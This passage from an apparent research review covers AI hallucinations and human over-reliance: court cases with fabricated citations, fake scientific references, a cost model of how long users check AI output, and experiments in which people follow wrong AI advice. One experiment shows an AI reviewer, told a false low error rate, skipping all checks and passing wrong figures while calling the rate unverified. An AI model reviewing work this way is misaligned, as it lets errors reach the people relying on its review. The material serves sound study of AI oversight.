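Oumi and the broadcasters collected answers and looked for errors in them, whereas court records include a case only after someone has found an error. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. It includes rulings in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that an AI made up, along with a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Accusations from the other side are not enough for a case to be included. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

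Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented material. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. The lawyers had used ChatGPT to oppose the dismissal of a passenger's injury claim. When the court questioned the cases they cited, they submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false cases instead of correcting the record.

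The judge attached one of those fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, which lawyers use to check citations, added the fake opinion's full text and linked its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Both companies removed the text within days. They now put a warning on any ruling that discusses invented citations.

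The number of American cases has grown quickly. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, used Charlotin's data to count 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. People without a lawyer were responsible for 405 of the 668, lawyers for 256 and judges for four. The warnings on Westlaw and Lexis provide a check on these totals. In early June, when Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw had 797. The three counts differ by up to a quarter, which is fairly close for lists with different rules and staff.

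Coverage is thinner outside the United States because court documents are harder to get. A British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Differences between countries' totals would mostly reflect how open their courts are and how hard someone has looked.

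#### Whether the number is falling

Robert reports that the worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He may well be right, but the figures are weaker evidence for that explanation than they look.

Only 54 days of the fourth quarter had passed, and at the same pace it would end with about 200 cases. Cases also seem to reach the database late. In May, Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* quoted Charlotin as saying the flow had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. By November his counts for the first two quarters were both well above 400, probably because he had since found more rulings. The third quarter's 376 may grow too. Rulings also take time to appear, since a court has to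 receive a filing, notice the fault and write about it. Judges may also have stopped discussing a problem that no longer surprises them.

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with the check that would find it. Anyone can expose a fake case by looking up its citation on a free website. To find out whether a real case has since been overturned, a lawyer needs a service that tracks later rulings. To find out whether the case supports the point, someone has to read it carefully. And only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a brief concedes an argument that could have been won. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes made that last kind of mistake.

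Fake cases are also the easiest errors for a software company to remove, because it can connect the model to a database of real cases. If lawyers switched to such tools, Charlotin's count could fall sharply while misreadings of real cases remained just as common. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a November 2026 Delaware ruling, *Leiske v. Kidd*, about a lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. The cited cases were real, so looking them up would not have revealed the errors.

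The record can't provide an error rate either. Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The total of 2,334 is indeed tiny compared with the number of documents courts receive. But nobody knows how many of those AI helped to write, or how many contain a false citation that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. UNC Law Library calls it "somewhat chilling" to see only the people who got caught, and only when the court reported it. For a rate, it cites a 2025 test by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that draw on real case law gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. That rate covers the tools' answers, and the share that lawyers then copy into a filing is a separate figure, presumably much smaller.

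The court cases show that people act on false AI output even when the penalty is severe and checking takes a minute. By July 2026, when lawyers had known about *Mata v. Avianca* for three years, American courts had imposed fines or other payments in 155 of the cases from 2025 and 2026, including four above $50,000 in 2025 alone.

### Scientific references and clinical notes

Unlike lawyers, most scientists don't have opponents who gain by finding their mistakes, or at least not ones who look up every reference. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for uncaught errors by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. Yin estimated that there were 146,932 references to nonexistent works in 2025 alone, and regards that figure as conservative. Moderators and journals had stopped only a fraction of them.

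This number counts references, while Charlotin's 2,334 counts court cases, each of which may contain a dozen fakes, so the two aren't comparable. Comparing the methods is more useful. Yin started with the papers rather than with complaints, so the count includes errors that readers, reviewers and editors had all missed. Like a citation lookup, Yin's method would not catch a real paper cited for the opposite of what it says.

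Yin also found that the false references were spread thinly over many papers. As with the paracetamol answer, a spot check offers little protection. If one of a paper's forty references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss it seven times out of eight. False references were more common in fields that had taken up AI quickly, in papers whose style suggested AI help, and among small teams of early-career researchers. These patterns don't prove that a particular reference came from a chatbot, because people also garble references by hand, but the sharp rise since language models came into wide use is much harder to explain without chatbots.

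AI-drafted clinical notes are even harder to audit, because omissions like those in the Yale study that Axios described can't be found by searching a database of published papers. An auditor needs a recording or transcript of the appointment and has to decide which of the patient's statements belonged in the note. The next doctor will have only the note, while the doctor who signs the draft could notice an omission from memory, but only if they still remember the appointment clearly and have time to read the draft properly.

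Medicine also has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, and patient records are private, so a public list of harmful omissions in notes would be short even if such omissions were common. A study like Yale's, which examines the drafts themselves, is better evidence than reported incidents, though it applies only to the software and clinics it covered.

Sometimes an error comes out only because a journalist checks. *The Future of Truth* is a book about how AI is shaping public discourse. Its author, who had presumably thought about the risk more than most people, admitted in May that the book contained more than half a dozen fabrications or misattributions, according to Scientific American.

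### What users report

Surveys can cover the many cases that never reach a court or an audit. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 66% named AI output that is "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration. This survey item is the nearest thing to a direct question about partly correct answers.

The 66% is the share of developers who chose that option, not the share of AI code that is almost right. A developer could choose it after one bad afternoon or after a year of them. More importantly, people can be frustrated only by errors they have noticed. Programmers notice many, because faulty code often crashes or fails a test. But if an AI-written program rounded every invoice down without showing an error message, its user wouldn't be frustrated until they noticed. If tools improved so that the remaining errors were fewer but harder to see, the 66% could fall even as each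 error did more harm.

Surveying more people doesn't remove this problem. Huang and colleagues' 2026 study for Anthropic covered more than 80,000 people, so chance has very little effect on its results, but those people could describe only the errors they knew about. Someone who has never noticed a chatbot make a mistake may have a reliable chatbot or may never have checked.

People's stated trust in AI is weak evidence of whether they check its answers. In BBC research from October 2025, cited in the EBU and BBC's report, just over a third of British adults and almost half of those under 35 said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. In the report's main study, journalists found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of AI answers about news. Some of the people who expressed complete trust were probably over-relying on AI, but the survey asked about summaries in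 general, and respondents may have been thinking of a summarized email rather than news.

Other readers know that the answers are unreliable and use them anyway. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. The share who actually check the answers may be lower, since people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible and may open a page without finding the sentence that supports the answer. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, the share of respondents using AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

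If most readers don't open the links, sourcing faults, the most common problem in both audits, do less direct damage than the headline figures suggest. Hardly anyone would discover that a link is useless or use a good one to catch a false statement.

Accepting a "good enough" answer can be sensible. A reader who wants to know roughly why the bin collectors in Birmingham are on strike loses little if Perplexity has reworded a union leader's quotation, as it did in the EBU and BBC study. But they would be unwise to accept the same reliability when asking whether a new law applies to them. Survey questions usually cover AI answers as a whole, so the results can't show whether people check more when more depends on the answer.

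## Models of how much a user should check

Users who don't check an AI tool's answers pass on all its errors, but checking everything may take up all the time the tool saves. How much a user should check depends on how often the tool is wrong, how long it takes to find an error, and how serious a missed error would be. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) combines these factors in a model that gives the best number of minutes to spend checking.

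### Lijo's checking model

Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool for one-page briefs containing figures from companies' accounts. In the model, each draft has either one error or none, and *q* is the share of drafts that have one. An error takes κ (kappa) minutes to find on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the analyst has already looked. Repairing it takes *R* minutes. If the analyst misses it, someone will later spend *c* minutes dealing with the consequences. The analyst knows all these numbers and picks the checking time, *V*, that makes this expected total as small as possible:

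*V* + *q* × (chance of finding the error × *R* + chance of missing it × *c*)

The chance of missing an error after *V* minutes of checking is e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error. B. O. Koopman worked out this formula for the US Navy in the 1940s. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, then 10 minutes to fix if the analyst catches it or 600 if the analyst misses it. The analyst would miss 82% of errors after checking for one minute, 37% after five and 9% after twelve.

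If the tool's error rate is 10%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error. Checking each draft for one more minute takes 1,000 minutes, and each error the analyst finds saves 590 minutes, the difference between repairing it and missing it. The extra checking is worthwhile while many errors remain. When only about 8.5 are left, another minute per draft finds roughly a fifth of them, or 1.7 errors, which saves only about as much time as the checking takes. The analyst should therefore stop when about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. In general, this threshold is κ ÷ (*c* − *R*), here 5 ÷ 590.

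Reducing the error rate from 10% to 0.85% takes κ × ln(*q* ÷ threshold) minutes of checking per draft, which is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. If the tool's error rate is already below 0.85%, the best checking time is zero.

Suppose the analyst instead believes the tool's error rate is 1%, a tenth of the true rate. The same formula gives 5 × ln(1.18), or about 50 seconds of checking, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. This analyst saves about 12 minutes on each draft before it goes out. But once the consequences of missed errors are included, each draft takes 52 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the well-informed analyst.

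Underrating the tool wastes much less time than overrating it. An analyst who thinks the tool is ten times worse than it is, and so expects an error in every draft, checks for 24 minutes and wastes about 7 minutes per draft overall, compared with 33 minutes for an analyst who overrates it by the same factor.

### Why a better tool makes work faster but not cleaner

The formula for the threshold does not include the tool's error rate, so a well-informed user stops checking at the same level of remaining risk with a bad tool as with a fairly good one. Only the time it takes to reach that level changes. The table uses Lijo's example. "Escaped" is the share of all drafts that go out with an error.

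| Drafts with an error | Well-informed user: minutes | Escaped | User who thinks the tool ten times better: minutes | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 0 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

When the tool's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the well-informed user saves 17 minutes a draft but passes on as many errors as before. The work contains fewer errors only when the tool's error rate falls below the threshold. For someone who overrates the tool, the improvement from 10% to 3% reduces the errors passed on, because this user has stopped checking and passes on every error the tool makes.

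A better tool can make the work worse if its reputation improves faster than its accuracy. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but a user who knew the old rate now believes it is 1%. They cut their checking from 12 minutes to under one minute, and uncaught errors rise from 0.85% to 4.2% of drafts. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result with a model in which a worker divides limited effort among projects. When workers overrate the AI, they can withdraw so much effort that a more capable system lowers total output. When they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

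Faster checking, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If an error took 2.5 minutes to find instead of 5, the well-informed user of the 10% tool would check for about 8 minutes and miss an error in only 0.42% of drafts.

### Proving that checking is unnecessary

A user can safely stop checking if the tool's error rate is below 0.85%, but the only way to learn the rate is to check a lot of drafts. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of finding no errors in 352 drafts would be 0.9915³⁵², or about 5%. A user who checks 352 drafts and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. Dividing three by the threshold gives an approximate number of drafts to check, in this case 354.

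Auditing 352 drafts at 20 minutes each would take 117 hours. The audits have to be thorough, since an auditor who misses errors will wrongly count drafts as clean. If one draft contains an error, the user needs about 560 audits instead of 352 to reach the same confidence. A good tool can also easily fail the test. One with an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, would produce 352 drafts without an error only about a quarter of the time.

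The user needs more clean audits when a missed error would do more harm. If a missed error wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would fall to 0.08% and the user would need about 3,600. The result would apply only to the kind of task the user had audited.

### Several errors and other ways of searching

The model allows only one error per draft, but a long answer may contain several. Its *q* is also the chance that the whole draft contains an error, not the chance that a given claim is wrong. Even if each claim is 99.9% likely to be right, about 2% of answers with 20 independent claims contain an error, which is more than twice the threshold. Each claim would have to be right about 99.96% of the time before checking stopped being worthwhile. The model also doesn't account for errors that cluster, where finding one is a good reason to keep looking for others.

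Real searches don't always follow Koopman's formula either. Lijo tried one alternative in which errors became harder to find the longer the user looked, and another in which they became easier. The rule for checking time no longer held, and the share of errors that escaped changed with the tool's error rate. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, overrating the tool still made the work faster and less accurate, and in the other it made the work neither slower nor more accurate. Lijo also proves that, for any search pattern, believing the tool is better never gives a user reason to check more.

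The basic model assumes that users decide in advance how long to check and stick to it. If they instead stop as soon as they find an error, the best policy lets through an error in 0.60% of all drafts when the error rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. In this case, more accurate tools lead to slightly more missed errors.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes a user who looks long enough can find any error. A patient may not notice a missing warning about a drug interaction they have never heard of, however long they look. Suppose the user can't find a fifth of errors. With the 10% tool, 2% of drafts contain an error the user can't find, and another 0.85% contain one they could have found but didn't, for a total of 2.85%. With a 3% tool, the total is 1.45%. In this case, a better tool does leave fewer errors in the work, because it makes fewer that the user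 can't find. Since omissions are the most common serious errors in medical advice, Lijo's surprising result probably applies better to figures in a brief than to a patient's questions.

In the model, the draft is also finished before anyone checks it. But an AI agent may carry out a dozen steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checking partway through tasks of 8 to 16 steps with checking only at the end. Using a model to time the intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, or 36 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the intermediate checks made the task take slightly longer.

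### Unknown error rates and divided costs

Most users have only a vague idea of how often a tool is wrong. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. But "sometimes" could mean 2% or 30%. In Lijo's example, a 2% error rate calls for about 4 minutes of checking and a 30% rate for 18.

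The person who checks may also not be the person who loses time to a missed error. Suppose the 600 minutes fall mostly on the employer and the clients, and the analyst expects to lose only 60. The analyst's own threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. If the tool has a 10% error rate, an analyst who knows that rate but considers only their own time will check nothing, and twelve times as many errors will escape as the employer would want.

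Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In their model, a small difference in a worker's skill at checking can cause a sudden switch between these options. A better AI can also lower the quality of some people's work, because the improvement may be just enough to make workers who are bad at checking stop doing the task by hand and give it to the AI without checking.

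The researchers used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how to fit the model to data. Out of 38 cases, one clinician working alone got every finding right in 17, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help in 15. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The researchers estimated that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on a difference of one case, so it illustrates the method rather than testing the theory.

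An employer could encourage checking by paying for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error raises accuracy by ten percentage points. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the same effort raises accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so the bonus for each correct answer must be a hundred times larger to make the effort worthwhile. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids this problem. They propose planting some errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the employer controls how often a careful reviewer earns a reward.

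### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the checking model on AI systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had written from the accounts of three companies. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo changed one in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error left in a brief counted as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

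When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But the increase was abrupt, and in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of them, and at 10% or higher it checked everything in every review.

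Lijo then used drafts with an error rate of 30% and told the reviewer in some runs that the rate was 3%. In 29 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Based on the times given in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Whenever an error got through, the reviewer had not looked up any line that would have exposed it. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

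This experiment is good evidence that one AI reviewer follows the arithmetic in its prompt, but weak evidence about people, who usually aren't told how large a loss an error would cause. It also couldn't test whether better tools leave the number of undetected errors unchanged. Nine lookups always exposed the planted error, so no error went undetected when the reviewer checked everything.

The drafts that Lijo left unaltered show what unnecessary checking costs. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. That is more than double the 67 clean audits that a 4.5% threshold requires, although many briefs covered the same companies and so weren't fully independent. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the whole job, and neither method let an error through.

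### Why people miss rare errors

The user in Lijo's model searches equally well whether errors are common or rare, but people looking for objects in pictures miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

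Missing a larger share of errors can be sensible when errors are rare. In Lijo's model, a well-informed user misses 8.5% of errors when the tool is wrong 10% of the time and 85% when it is wrong 1% of the time, because a long search for a rare error isn't worth the effort. People can also miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, even though they miss a larger share of them. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues reported, people would miss 350 targets in 10,000 images when targets were common and 30 when they were rare. Missing a larger share of rare targets is a problem when each miss does so much harm that the search should stay thorough, as with tumours.

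*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other things about as well as when targets were more common, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

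The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose seldom gets such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. In some categorization tasks, people without feedback shift in the opposite direction and start to see the rare category where it isn't. The figures for visual search therefore may not apply to false statements in text, which often look just like true ones until the reader checks another source.

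In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They base this on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. The explanation fits Bainbridge's observation that even motivated operators can't watch an uneventful display for long. If they are right, a user who spends 12 minutes checking a draft may search it for only six, so measuring the time spent would overstate how much checking took place.

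### Effort and rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, though some psychologists treat it as an unavoidable bias. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, though not necessarily consciously. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

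Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. On the hardest mazes, where highlighting the AI's route saved the most effort, it reduced over-reliance. It made no clear difference on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on medium ones, where they had expected it to help. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following it took a lot of work. When the route changed colour after passing through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

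In one study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. These results fit Lijo's model, in which people check more when errors are easier to find or have worse consequences if missed. *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, also argues that the usual incentives in work with AI contribute to over-reliance.

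The mazes made checking easy, however, because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake that anyone could confirm without special knowledge. A false drug dose has no such visible sign. The AI's error rate also stayed the same, so the studies don't show whether people check less as a tool improves. Rewards may have less effect when errors are rare. In the search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's rarity had a stronger effect than its reward, though giving different targets different rewards did help people find the rare ones.

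### Predictions for experiments on people

Lijo's model makes four predictions that experiments could test on people. The experiment with AI reviewers supported the first and last, though checking rose less smoothly than the first implies.

| Prediction | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking by the same number of minutes, until checking stops | Tell people the true error rate and vary it | Checking time that stays the same or follows accuracy instead |
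| Above the threshold, a better tool doesn't reduce escaped errors among well-informed users | Do the same, then audit the finished work | Fewer escaped errors as the tool improves |
| Making answers easier to check reduces both escaped errors and total time, including later repairs | Give half the participants answers with sources or tests | No improvement, or faster work with more errors |
| Overrating the tool makes work faster and worse | Tell half the participants that the error rate is lower than it is | Equally careful checking in both groups |

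Existing results can't easily replace these tests. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly were faster and more often wrong, which seems to match the fourth prediction. But as Lijo points out, they may have overrated the tool, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment would have almost no consequences for them. An experiment that varied the stakes could distinguish between these explanations.

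Another experiment could test whether the low-prevalence effect applies to AI answers. Researchers could vary the error rate between groups, tell participants the true rate, and have everyone check for exactly ten minutes. In Lijo's model, participants would find about 86% of the errors at every rate. If they found a smaller share when errors were rare, the model would be overestimating how well people check answers from accurate tools.

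## Experiments in which the public receives wrong AI advice

Researchers can most easily know which advice is wrong by planting the errors themselves. In the usual experiment, some participants have an AI assistant whose answers the researchers secretly control, while others do the same task alone. The researchers assign participants at random, so a difference between large groups should come from the advice rather than from differences between the people in them.

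The group without AI shows how often people make the same mistake on their own. If 80% of participants give the same wrong answer as a chatbot, but 60% would have given it anyway, the chatbot has misled only 20% of all participants.

### Reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

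In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

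People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. They were also more confident (77% versus 65%), and their confidence didn't clearly fall as the chatbot made more errors.

The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm than the 79.8%, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. People with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people without one, averaging about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%). If they treated a worse chatbot the same way, it would have to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before they would do better alone.

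Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, and the researchers count all of these cases as surrender. That count doesn't distinguish people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing from people who copied the answer without reading it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's broader claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but results from seven puzzles can't establish that.

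The other two experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested whether a time limit or rewards would change how people used the chatbot. The table covers only puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds a puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
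| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The negative difference under time pressure could be due to chance. The effect of rewards and feedback was much larger. Participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected more than twice as much of the wrong advice as the group without rewards, and slightly less of the right advice, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious.

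Participants who received rewards and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. Rewards and feedback also helped people who had no advice. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles, compared with 63.3% for puzzles with the chatbot available, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not help people overall when they were trying hard.

The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it can't show which of them made the difference. Feedback quickly shows people that a chatbot is unreliable when it is wrong on every second puzzle. But if a chatbot were wrong 2% of the time, nearly all the feedback would be reassuring and might teach people to check less.

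### Film details and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but in ordinary life people can say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people had that option. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

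The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. After it failed to respond to about 10% of requests in the first experiment, the researchers showed wrong answers they had generated in advance. The table gives the share of questions to which people answered "I don't know".

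| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot | No | 36% | 6% |
| Answers generated in advance | No | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% |
| Confidence ratings added | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Payment reminders added | No | 32% | 2% |
| Payment reminders added | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

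The effect is large in every row. It was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in Google's AI Overviews.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" and accuracy figures come from the experiment with the largest drop. The confidence figures come from a later experiment with different people, in which those without AI said "I don't know" only 17% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged guessing.

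In the confidence experiment, unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 30% and got 28% of answers right, so they had a realistic idea of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence was 76%, but 10% of answers were right.

In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. As with AA-Omniscience's net score, answering is worthwhile on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI in the confidence experiment were right 17% of the time, so each answer lost them more than 6 cents on average. Payment made people more careful. They requested advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. The researchers predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no clear sign of this.

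Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice, because following good advice is usually sensible. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what the participants knew. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right 80% of the time should expect to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer, and a wrong answer about the colour of a uniform looks as plausible as a right one. However, people without AI got more than a quarter of the answers right, so some people with AI clearly gave up correct memories for the chatbot's false answers.

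The choice of model also matters. The researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same kind of question. All three failed the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. Many people who asked a leading chatbot these questions at home would have received much better answers.

### Near misses with web search available

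In both of these studies, people could check the chatbot against little except their own reasoning or memory. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead gave 199 people a chatbot and a button that opened Google's search results, and let them use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot's first answer was wrong on three of them.

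The wrong answers were close to correct. When asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot named a mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Mosquitoes cause far more deaths, but they don't eat people. When asked which country has the most forest per person, it named French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country.

Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on who they were. For every one of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one ordinary website, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to message the experiment's own chatbot. Participants were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, but they opened ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

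That suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also made them reject right ones. Overall, people who thought the questions were harder for the chatbot were slightly less accurate. Trust had the opposite effects, raising accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowering it when the chatbot was wrong.

Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy. People who generally used other AI tools more were more accurate, but any given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more. The test was also unusually unfavorable to web search, because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A quick search could therefore easily appear to confirm the error.

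Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the other half had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues therefore treat the effect as specific to wrong answers, but the simpler reading is that people agree more with a friendly chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The study found no clear effect of warmth on accuracy.

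The sample probably leaves out some of the heaviest over-reliers. Most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who matched the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they assumed these people weren't making an effort. Outside an experiment, accepting every answer that quickly would be a clear case of over-reliance.

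### Errors scattered through longer answers

In the study by Liu and colleagues, a chatbot gave 77 participants answers that mixed errors with true statements, which are harder to judge than a single mistake such as the wrong name for an animal. The chatbot's summary of a science article contained 11 planted errors, and its advice on a trip to Copenhagen drew on a set of 20. If a participant challenged an error, the chatbot repeated it and gave a plausible reason. The summary and travel tasks are the closest to the paracetamol answer.

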